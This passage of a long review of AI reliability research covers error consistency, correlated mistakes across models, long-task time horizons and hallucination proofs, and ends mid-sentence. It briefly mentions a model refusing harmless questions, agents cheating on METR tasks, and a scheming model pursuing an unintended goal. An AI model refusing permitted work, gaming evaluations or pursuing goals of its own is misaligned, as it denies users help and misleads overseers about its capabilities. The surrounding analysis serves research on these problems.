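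Some participants pointed out that developers are training AI agents to complete long tasks, which requires sticking to a plan. Variation between attempts can be deliberate, as when a good poker player bluffs at random. An older objection is that inconsistency would not make a powerful system safe. When Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, argued in a 2023 blog post that more intelligent systems tend to behave less consistently, one reader replied that humans may be less consistent than amoebas but kill them all the time with ordinary cleaning products.

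Sohl-Dickstein told critics of the 2026 paper that it concerns the kind of errors that remain rather than their number. Developers work hard to reduce total error, but they don't try to control how it divides into bias and variance. He argued that an unintended goal would be less dangerous if it differed between copies of a model and changed over time than if all the copies shared it. The errors of a scheming model that consistently brought about an unwanted result would count as bias. He also expects measured trends to predict the behaviour of future systems better than thought experiments do. He agreed that parts of the blog post had been sloppy, and the team revised it to make clear that their measure covers only the share of error that comes from variance.

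His point about schemers holds only if the test gives the model a chance to act on its goal. His case for extrapolation also needs a regular trend, and there isn't one for model size, because the direction of the trend depends on the difficulty of the questions, the model family and the measure.

### Which findings hold up

The link between long reasoning and random error is the strongest finding, and Hägele and colleagues also describe it that way. Differences in accuracy can't easily explain it. Models are less accurate on questions that take more reasoning, which would normally lower error-incoherence, but error-incoherence rose. In the comparison of long and short answers to the same question, accuracy was nearly equal.

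It is less clear that long reasoning causes the inconsistency. As with the logic puzzles of Gema and colleagues, attempts that are going badly may simply run longer, and raising the reasoning budget slightly reduced the random share in most models. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested cause more directly by switching reasoning on and off in the same Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. Each model answered every problem in five benchmarks eight times. Althoubi then calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem would match:

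C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong answers to a problem, and n_a is the number that gave the particular wrong answer a. If six wrong answers split four to two, C is (12 + 2)/30, or 0.47. Switching reasoning on raised the average C in all ten comparisons. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, the smaller model's average rose from 0.38 to 0.51. The average also rose in all nine comparisons limited to problems on which the model made at least two mistakes in each mode.

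Reasoning therefore made the remaining mistakes more alike, which makes them harder to outvote. But it also reduced the share of problems that a model got wrong more than half the time, from 37% to 14% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled, so voting recovered about a quarter of the available improvement in mathematics with or without reasoning. This is compatible with the finding on reasoning length, because a model that alternates between the right answer and one particular wrong answer has a high variance even though all its mistakes are identical.

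Althoubi also cites a 2025 study in which Tan and colleagues looked for questions that a model got wrong in the same way on all fifteen attempts. Such errors were at least as common in larger models as in smaller ones. This is evidence against expecting the errors that remain in larger models to be mostly random.

The claim that larger models fail more incoherently does not hold in general. Averaging does help, but this follows from the arithmetic and applies only when someone can collect several answers before acting. The optimizer experiment shows that bias can fall faster than variance in a small artificial system. The evidence supports forecasting inconsistent failures on long, hard tasks with clear right answers, but it is a very weak basis for predicting whether a much more capable system would pursue a goal of its own.

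### Mistakes that different models share

A vote among different models could remove some systematic errors if the models make different ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. In one collection of results, covering 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In another collection, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

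Models from the same company, or with the same design, agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Kim and colleagues note that Goel and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2025 with another measure. If this pattern continues, voting across models will remove a smaller share of errors as models improve. But part of the pattern may come from wrong answer keys, because good models that agree on the correct answer seem to share a mistake when the key is wrong.

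Shared errors sharply reduce the value of extra votes. When every pair of voters has the same error correlation r, a panel of k voters is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models judged about 1,000 items, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. The panel was therefore worth 9/4.13, or about 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item in the whole set.

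Forecasting errors are even more strongly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from other research on different questions.

The average correlation between models' errors doesn't determine how often all the models fail at once. Suppose that every model fails on the same 5% of questions, and that on the rest each model fails independently 20% of the time. The share of questions that all m models get wrong is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^m. This is 24% for one model, 5.8% for three and 5.0% for nine, and adding more models can't bring it below 5%.

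When every model gets a question wrong, any system that works by choosing one of their answers is wrong too. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this floor on the error rate with up to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

| Test | Best single model | Questions every model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics, open answers) | 83.6% | 17 of 330 (5.2%) |
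| Competitive programming | 82.5% | 5 of 63 (7.9%) |
| GPQA Diamond, multiple choice | 84.6% | 0 of 130 |
| GPQA Diamond, open answers | 77% | 10 of 79 (12.7%) |

The two GPQA results show how much the question format matters. When dozens of models choose among four options, at least one is likely to pick the right answer, if only by luck. Shared failures appeared once Chen removed the options. The counts are small, so the percentages are uncertain.

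Simple votes usually fell well short of the ceiling. Chen tried every group of three from a pool of 15 models. On average, the majority vote was 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member on a hard test, and 2 points less accurate on an easier one. Weaker models can outvote a stronger one, so shared mistakes aren't the only cause of the shortfall. When Chen combined different models of similar accuracy, the combination beat repeated answers from the single best model by an average of 2.7 points.

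*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar result. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Choosing models from different developers only partly reduces the errors they share. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) studied pairs of 15 open models that judged whether claims were true, reading the judgements from the models' internal activity instead of their written answers. The average error correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was similar, at 8.9% for different families and 9.8% for the same family. With another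 way of reading the judgements, this share was slightly higher for different families.

Their formula shows why. If the two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

When two models each have an error rate of 20%, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15% reduces shared errors to 6.8%.

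## Occasional mistakes and long tasks

A model that answers 98% of questions correctly will get one in 50 wrong on average. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 answers are right is 0.98^50, or about 36%. Even a rare kind of error can therefore make a model unreliable when many answers in a row have to be right.

### Easy questions that the best models still miss

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names or layout but need the same skill. Each model answered every question six times without tools.

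The researchers scored consistency as well as accuracy. If a model got c of its six answers to a question right, the chance that four answers picked at random from the six are all right is C(c, 4)/C(6, 4). A single wrong answer lowers this from 1 to one-third. Multiplying the results for the four questions in a family gives the chance that all 16 picked answers are right. The table shows these scores for seven of the models.

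| Model | One answer right | Four answers to the same question right | All 16 answers in a family right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

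The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single answers, with an average of 96.9%. Their average fell when they had to answer every question in a family correctly, and most of that drop came from the variants. Requiring four right answers to the same question lowered the average only to 95.5%, while requiring four right answers to each of the four questions in a family lowered it to 85.8%.

GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, made mostly systematic errors. It got all 16 answers right 92% of the time, but if its mistakes had been independent, it would have done so only 70% of the time (0.978^16). It gave a wrong answer on 2.2% of attempts, and the chance that four attempts at the same question were all wrong was 2.1%. Nearly all its errors therefore came from about a dozen questions that it almost always got wrong, and asking again would not have helped. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was much more erratic.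 It failed 31% of single attempts, but the chance of four failures on the same question was only 16%.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks, because the best ones gave at least one right answer in every family. That standard is very easy to meet, since a model needs only one right answer out of 16, on any of the four variants. A model that always fails one variant has a specific, repeatable weakness, even if it can solve the other three. Some of these weaknesses are widespread. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 of the family's 89 wrong answers.

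### How the questions were chosen

The researchers wrote questions that at least one of five models from spring 2026 got wrong at least once in four attempts. A reviewer also had to judge that the question was simple to explain and needed no expertise, and that a failure by a leading model would look absurd. At least one model had to get each variant wrong too. The researchers then gave each original question to four people, who had only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and dropped it if fewer than three got it right. After a check for ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys, 136 of the 315 question families remained.

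Because of this selection, the 86% understates how often a model will handle an ordinary easy request, since a random sample of easy questions would contain far fewer that models get wrong. But 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so they failed on questions chosen to expose the weaknesses of older models.

People also make mistakes on questions that are "easy for people". On the original questions that remained, a single person was right 90.8% of the time, less than the best models scored on a single attempt. The researchers attribute all of those misses to human error rather than unclear questions. They did not test people on the variants or ask them the same question repeatedly, so nobody knows what a person would score on whole families.

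About 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, most often by misjudging a position or direction or by miscounting objects. That share depends partly on the mix of questions, 58% of which included an image. But models also did worse on questions with images. The nine best models got all 16 answers right in 83% to 97% of the text-only families and 64% to 89% of those with images.

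More test-time compute helped much less with images than with text. When the researchers reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its family score on mathematics and rule-following fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, but its vision score fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. This is probably because a model can check a calculation by redoing it, while longer reasoning doesn't correct what it misread in the picture.

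Smaller models generally did worse than larger ones from the same developer. But Gemini 4 Neon beat Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 beat Claude Opus 5.5, largely because Opus refused to answer some harmless questions.

### Earlier tests with small changes

Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that larger language models still made mistakes on questions that people found easy. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) studied one such question in detail: "Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have?" The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister.

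GPT-4's accuracy ranged from nearly 0% with one pair of numbers to nearly 100% with another, although changing the numbers should not make the puzzle harder. Across four versions, GPT-4o averaged 59% and Claude 3 Opus 51%, and most other models scored below 40%. The models did much better on control questions about the same family, such as how many girls there are in total. So they could do the arithmetic and understand the family relationships, but they failed to combine the two reliably.

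After the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the puzzle, its accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions, but it still did badly on a similar puzzle about Alice and Bob. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after the original puzzle became public, showed the same pattern. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the original puzzle was in Claude's training data.

Models trained to reason did better, but many still gave inconsistent results. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97% on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 and 59% on a version of the puzzle about friends. A smaller model trained on R1's reasoning scored 94% and 0.3% on the same two tests. OpenAI's o1-preview varied much less, although Nezhurina and colleagues could not rule out that it had seen similar puzzles. All these models are more than a year old, and the study covers only a few closely related puzzles. *Humanity's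 First Exam* tests far more skills, and its results suggest that sensitivity to small changes has become rarer in the best models but has not disappeared.

### The compounding-error argument

If one mistake ruins a task, even a tiny error rate seems to make long tasks hopeless. When each step succeeds with probability p, all n steps succeed with probability p^n. The AI researcher Yann LeCun used this reasoning in a 2023 debate to argue that language models are unsuited to long outputs. They are autoregressive, meaning that they produce one token at a time based on the earlier ones, so an early mistake stays in the text that later tokens build on. One of his slides was titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, 2025).

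The same formula also shows how much a small improvement can achieve. Setting p^n equal to a required success rate s and solving for n gives the longest task that a model can complete at that rate:

n = ln s / ln p

| Success per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 | Less than 1 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 | 10 |
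| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 | 100 |

Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth makes the achievable task ten times as long. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% would barely change the score on a short test, but it would take a model from failing most 100-step tasks to completing most of them. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that short benchmarks can make progress look slower than it is. Any floor on the error rate also matters more in long tasks. If errors per step could never fall below 0.1%, then under these assumptions no amount of scale would get a model past 693 steps at 50% success.

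LeCun's conclusion rests on three assumptions: that nothing corrects a mistake, that errors are independent, and that the error rate stays constant.

Suppose a model makes errors on 1% of steps but fixes 90% of them before continuing. The rate of uncorrected errors is then 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps successfully rises from 37% to 90%. If the model also spoils one correct step in a thousand while checking, the error rate is about 0.2% and the chance of success is 82%. Correction at a fixed rate only postpones the decline, since even with an error rate of 0.1%, the chance of success falls back to 37% at 1,000 steps. But some tasks allow a check at the end, such as running a program's tests. If a model succeeds 37% of the time, can recognise success and can start again, it has a 90% chance of succeeding within five attempts. This doesn't work if the first failure does lasting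 damage or the check misses the error.

When errors cluster in certain tasks, more tasks are error-free than if the same number of errors occurred independently. Suppose a model errs on 1% of steps. If its errors are independent, it completes 37% of 100-step tasks. If it never errs in half the tasks and errs on 2% of steps in the other half, its average error rate is still 1%, but it completes 57%. For the same reason, the best model in *Humanity's First Exam* got far more families completely right than it would have if its errors were independent.

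The formula assumes a constant error rate, so it is too pessimistic if models get better during a task and too optimistic if they get worse. Experiments on long, simple tasks have found that they can get worse.

### What happens to accuracy during a long task

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires almost no knowledge or planning. They gave models a list of words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They first tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without extended reasoning.

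All but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. Even so, the best model, with 32 billion parameters, was more likely than not to have made a mistake within 15 turns. At a constant 99% success rate per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to reach that point. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones, even though they had no advantage in knowledge and almost none on the first turn, so scale here improved reliability at a skill the models already had.

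To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. Even when every earlier answer was correct, accuracy was somewhat lower on the hundredth turn than on the first, so the length of the conversation accounted for some of the decline. This effect largely disappeared in models with more than 200 billion parameters. But all the models did worse as the history contained more errors, and larger size did not help. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text in the way it has begun, so a history full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

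Qwen3 models trained to reason did not show the effect and were just as accurate on the hundredth turn when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their training rewarded right answers instead of likely continuations, or because they worked out each turn without looking back at their earlier answers. Deleting the history helped models without reasoning, but telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

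The researchers also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could add no more than six. Among reasoning models, GPT-5 could add 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the error rate was constant, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 10,000 steps and Claude about one in 2,000. These results make it hard to argue that producing text one token at a time rules out long, accurate work. However, the task is artificial, and a short program could do it perfectly.

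Longer tasks can reduce accuracy even on their first steps. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Zhao ran four experiments on two open reasoning models, giving them shorter and longer versions of the same task. Doubling the number of steps lowered average accuracy on the steps that both versions shared every time. Much of the drop came from the longer lists of data in the prompt. Reasoning may stop a model from imitating its past mistakes, but some steps are still harder in a long task than in a short one.

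### Measuring tasks by how long they take people

Real tasks seldom divide into equal steps, so METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR runs each AI agent on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve that relates the agent's success to human time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

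Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for these curves. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human time, its success rate halves over every further stretch of a fixed length, just as a radioactive substance decays:

success = 0.5^(t/T)

Here t is the task's length and T is the 50% horizon, or half-life. Doubling the length squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of one-day tasks will complete a quarter of two-day tasks. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. The ratio is about a quarter, which is close to the predicted third given how noisy the data were. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks contain many steps, that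 failing any one of them can end the attempt, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

People's success fell more slowly. They completed about half of the 90-minute tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour ones. If their failure rate had been constant, they would have completed under 1% of the 12-hour tasks. This could mean that people are better at repairing mistakes, or just that the data combine people of different abilities.

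Ord later changed his mind. An analysis by Gus Hamilton convinced him that agents also become less likely to fail as a task goes on, as he explained in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Hamilton had used a Weibull curve:

success = 0.5^((t/T)^k)

This is the constant-rate formula when k = 1, and a k below 1 means the failure rate falls over time. Hamilton's estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI agents, compared with 0.37 for people. The table compares the two formulas for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

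| Failure rate | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on 48-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (k = 1) | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours | 10 minutes | 6% |
| Falling (k = 0.6) | 1.8 hours | 31 minutes | 37 seconds | 20% |

A falling failure rate makes very long tasks less hopeless, but it also means that the agent fails more often on short ones.

Zhao objects that these curves can't show how the failure rate changes within a task. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 1 hour and the other half a half-life of 16 hours. Overall success is then 45% on four-hour tasks and 36% on eight-hour tasks. If all tasks shared one constant failure rate, 45% success at four hours would imply 20% at eight, so the rate seems to fall even though it is constant within every task. Zhao proves that a curve of the kind METR fits, if shallow enough, could come from tasks with constant, falling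 or even rising failure rates.

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but its success rate varied widely between tasks of similar length. METR reports that, among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% success rate is therefore an average over tasks with very different success rates, and many of the failures are systematic. A user who knew which tasks GPT-5 always completed could rely on it for those tasks much more than the average suggests.

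### Is reliability catching up?

So far, horizons at 80% success have grown about as fast as those at 50%, without catching up. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, found that the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207 days. The 80% horizon was four to six times shorter.

A year later, both horizons were much longer, but the gap between them showed no sign of closing. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's risk report of May 2026 put the best public models at about 12 hours for 50% success and 1.5 hours for 80%, a ratio of eight. The estimated ranges were wide, at 5 to 61 hours for 50% success and 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes for 80%. Across recent models, the 80% horizon was four to ten times shorter than the 50% horizon.

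The lag in calendar time may nevertheless have become shorter because progress has sped up. METR published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, an eightfold gap is three doublings, or about 11 months. In 2025, a fourfold gap at seven months per doubling meant a lag of about 14 months. This comparison assumes that the 80% horizon is also growing at the faster pace.

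The trend in time horizons is better established than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler varied how human completion times were treated and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, while systematic errors in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Very long tasks are also scarce. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cheating is another problem, and Metavert reports that reviewers in the May assessment rejected as illegitimate at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

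Equal ratios of time don't always represent equal steps in difficulty, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Within that range, a slight improvement in reliability can make the 80% horizon several times longer, so the ratio between the two horizons is an imperfect measure of the gap.

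Results from other tests are mixed. Rabanser and colleagues (2026), cited by Kelly and colleagues, found that agents' consistency between runs had improved more slowly than their accuracy. On *Humanity's First Exam*, however, consistency improved quickly between successive models. The share of families in which a model got at least one of 16 answers wrong fell from 50% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 26% for Claude Fable 5.2, and from 17% for GPT-6 Astra to 8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Single-answer errors fell by about half in the Claude models and by about a third in the GPT models. At least on easy questions, then, consistency can improve as fast as accuracy or faster.

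Much less is known about time horizons at the high success rates that unsupervised work often requires. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result. It expects the trend to be similar to those at 50% and 80%. Even if that is right, the current 99% horizon is unclear. Ord notes that the Weibull curve and the one METR uses fit the data almost equally well, yet the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon 20 times shorter.

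## Proofs that some errors cannot be removed

Benchmarks measure how often current models fail, but they can't show whether a later model could avoid every error. Some researchers have tried to answer that question with proofs. Most of these proofs show that a failure must exist somewhere, without showing how often it would occur.

### The diagonal argument

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) treat a language model as a computer program that gives an answer to every possible question. They assume that each question has one true answer, which some program could compute. By their definition, a model hallucinates if it gets at least one question wrong at every stage of its training.

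Their proof adapts a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. With numbers as answers, it goes like this:

1. List all the models in some family, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate entry.
2. List all possible questions.
3. Let the true answer to question 1 be one more than model 1's answer, the true answer to question 2 be one more than model 2's answer, and so on.

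| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1's answer | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Model 2's answer | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Model 3's answer | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| True answer (step 3) | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| True answer (stronger version) | 5 | 8 | 6 |

Every model on the list is now wrong at least once. In the stronger version, the true answer to question n is one more than the largest answer that models 1 to n give to it. Model 1 is wrong on every question, model 2 on every question from the second onwards, and so on, so every model makes infinitely many errors. The list can include every existing language model, and adding parameters or training data only moves a model to a different position on it.

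The argument's weakness is that it defines the truth to contradict the models' answers. It proves that no model can be right under every possible truth, but not that any model is wrong about the actual world. Xu and colleagues argue that the result carries over because their formal world is part of the real one, but facts about the real world, such as the boiling point of water, were not chosen to contradict a model.

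In one of their examples, a more natural one, a model learns how some items rank, such as films, and must then say which of two new items ranks higher. Either order fits everything it has seen, so the truth can always be the opposite of its answer. This is the same problem as the arbitrary facts discussed earlier, but here there is no estimate of how often it arises.

The theorem gives no error rate. Under it, a model may decline any number of questions, and a model that never answers anything outside its training data makes no errors. Once it does answer such a question, the construction can make that answer wrong. Xu and colleagues think the theorem does not apply to models with search engines or databases, because these supply information about the truth beyond the training examples. They also exempt models with calculators and code interpreters, but a model with a fixed calculator is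 still a single program, so the same construction applies to the combination.

### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

Suppose question 1 comes up half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth, and so on. A model that answers only the first 20 questions correctly is wrong on infinitely many questions, yet only about one in a million of the answers it gives is wrong.

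Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, base their reply to Xu and colleagues on this point. They first strengthen the negative result by constructing a single set of true answers on which every model is wrong infinitely often. No program can compute these answers, because such a program would be a model that is always right. They then prove that, even for these answers, enough training data can make the probability of an error arbitrarily small.

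Their proof uses a "rote memorizer", which stores every training question with its answer and returns a blank for anything else. It errs only on questions that weren't in its training data, so its error rate is at most the missing mass. If questions followed the power law in the earlier example with s = 1.5, the missing mass would be about 0.09% after a billion examples.

In the worst case, the data needed grows exponentially with the length of the questions. There are about 4 × 10^28 possible strings of 20 letters and spaces, for instance. Suzuki and colleagues prove that no training method can avoid this growth without assumptions about the questions and answers. Natural language has patterns that a model can exploit, so they don't conclude that real models need this much data. They conclude that when hallucination is a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not the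 diagonal argument.

That is a convincing reply to anyone who uses the diagonal argument to explain the errors of today's chatbots. But the guarantee holds only if the training answers are correct, the truth does not change, and later questions come from the same distribution as the training questions. News violates the second condition because it changes what is true, and a user who deliberately looks for failures violates the third. Suzuki and colleagues also accept that whether a very small error rate is tolerable depends on the application.

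### Valid output or the full range of it

In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) studied whether a system can learn to produce new valid statements from valid examples alone. They define a language as an infinite set of valid strings. An opponent secretly picks one language from a known list and reveals its strings one at a time, so that every string eventually appears. After each one, the system must produce a string it hasn't seen. It succeeds if, from some point on, everything it produces is valid.

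They proved that a system can succeed for any list of languages, even an infinite one. This was surprising because Mark Gold had shown in the 1960s that identifying which language the opponent picked is often impossible. As *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) explains, their method keeps the candidate languages that fit the examples, arranges some of them so that each lies inside the one before, and generates from one of the smallest. This keeps the output valid but can leave out some valid strings.

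In a small example, the strings are the positive whole numbers, and either all of them are valid or all but one are. The system has seen 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, so the invalid number, if there is one, could be 4, 6, 7 or anything above 8. Here the method can produce any unseen number except the smallest, which is currently 4.

- If 4 is invalid, the system now avoids it.
- If 9 is invalid, the system may produce it for a while. Once every smaller number has appeared, 9 is the smallest unseen number, and the system avoids it from then on.
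- If every number is valid, the system is always leaving out one valid number.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether this loss of breadth was necessary, according to *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024). Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas studied the trade-off in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024). Kalai and colleagues summarize this line of work as showing that, for many kinds of language, a model that does more than repeat its training examples must either produce some invalid strings or leave out some valid ones.

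In the number example, the opponent holds back 10 and reveals other numbers. The system must eventually stop producing 10, because otherwise it would keep making an error if 10 were invalid. The opponent then reveals 10, holds back a larger unseen number, and repeats this forever. Every number eventually appears, so all of them were valid, yet the system has wrongly excluded a valid number infinitely many times.

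This trade-off has no specified rate, and the loss can be tiny. The cautious system in the example leaves out only one number at a time. In a chatbot, the loss might mean giving only the best-known examples of something.

The result also assumes that the system can't check its output. If it could look up whether a number was valid before producing it, it could have both validity and breadth. The game doesn't allow the system to abstain, but declining to produce doubtful strings would give up breadth anyway.

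### Questions that take too much computing

Some questions have a definite answer that takes too long to find. Kalai and colleagues give the example "What is the decryption of c?", where c is an encrypted message. If the encryption is secure, nobody without the key can find the answer in a feasible time, or even tell the right decryption from a random wrong one. But c may contain enough information to determine the answer, since usually only one key turns a long encrypted text into readable words. A model's errors on such questions therefore don't come from entropy, the source of the floor on loss.

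Their theorem about judging valid answers does give an error rate here. Suppose that 30% of the training examples contain the right decryption, because whoever wrote them had the key, and the rest say "I don't know". Half the responses in the theorem's test are valid, so right decryptions make up 15% of the test. A classifier that can't tell right decryptions from wrong ones does best by rejecting them all, which makes it wrong on that 15%. The bound is twice this figure, so a calibrated base model must give wrong decryptions at least about 30% of the time, less small corrections. As before, a model can avoid these errors by always abstaining, but it is then no longer calibrated.

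The assumption that the encryption is secure is standard but unproved. If someone had published the key, searching for it could remove the error. Running programs would not help, because they are subject to the same computational limit.

Xu and colleagues list other hard problems, such as deciding whether some of a given set of numbers add up to a target. They assume that a language model answers in polynomial time, meaning that its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, every such model must get some of these questions wrong. This result also doesn't establish how often models fail. The failures might all be on inputs far larger than anyone would type, and a model could decline to answer those.

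Their own experiment produced failures that the theorem can't explain. They asked five models, including versions of GPT-4, to list every string of a given length made from the letters a and b. The number of strings doubles with each extra letter, so no polynomial-time model can produce the full list at every length. But all five models had failed by length seven, where the full list has only 128 strings and the models had ample room to write it.

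### What abstaining costs

In reply to claims that hallucination is inevitable, Kalai and colleagues argue that this is true only of base models. Their counterexample is a system that uses a database to answer set questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and a calculator to work out sums such as 3 + 8. It says "I don't know" to everything else. If its database is correct, it never hallucinates. This doesn't contradict their theorem, because the system is badly calibrated. In their *Nature* article, they add that post-trained models should not hallucinate, and so should be poorly calibrated too.

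The diagonal argument still formally applies to the calculator. The calculator answers sums it has never seen, so there is a possible truth under which it is wrong, but under that truth 3 + 8 does not equal 11.

The system can do almost none of the things people use chatbots for. It can't summarize a letter, explain a joke or answer a question that isn't in its database. The example therefore proves that a system can avoid hallucination, but not that a broadly useful one can. The database system abstains whenever it finds no matching entry. A general assistant has to estimate whether its own answer is right. If its estimates are imperfect, it will withhold some right answers and give some wrong ones.

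In the earlier experiment, where a model abstained when its two answers disagreed, GPT-5 avoided about four wrong answers for each right one it withheld, and Gemini 3 Pro avoided about two. If a right answer earns one point, abstaining raised GPT-5's score when the penalty for a wrong answer was more than 0.23 points, and Gemini's when it was more than 0.53.

Whether abstaining removes an error or replaces it with another depends on the question. If nobody recorded a person's birthday, "I don't know" is the best possible reply. If the model would have answered correctly, abstaining is itself a mistake. If it would have answered wrongly but the answer was available elsewhere, abstaining is usually less harmful than a false answer but still leaves the question unanswered. In a summary for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues write that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining, but that their accuracy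 will never reach 100% because some questions are unanswerable regardless of a model's size or its ability to search and reason.

### Attempts to calculate a ceiling

The singleton bound puts a number on one kind of error, but only for calibrated models. Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, proposes a ceiling for any model on any task. Majumdar objects that diagonal proofs don't show how much failure to expect on a given task. The proposed ceiling is

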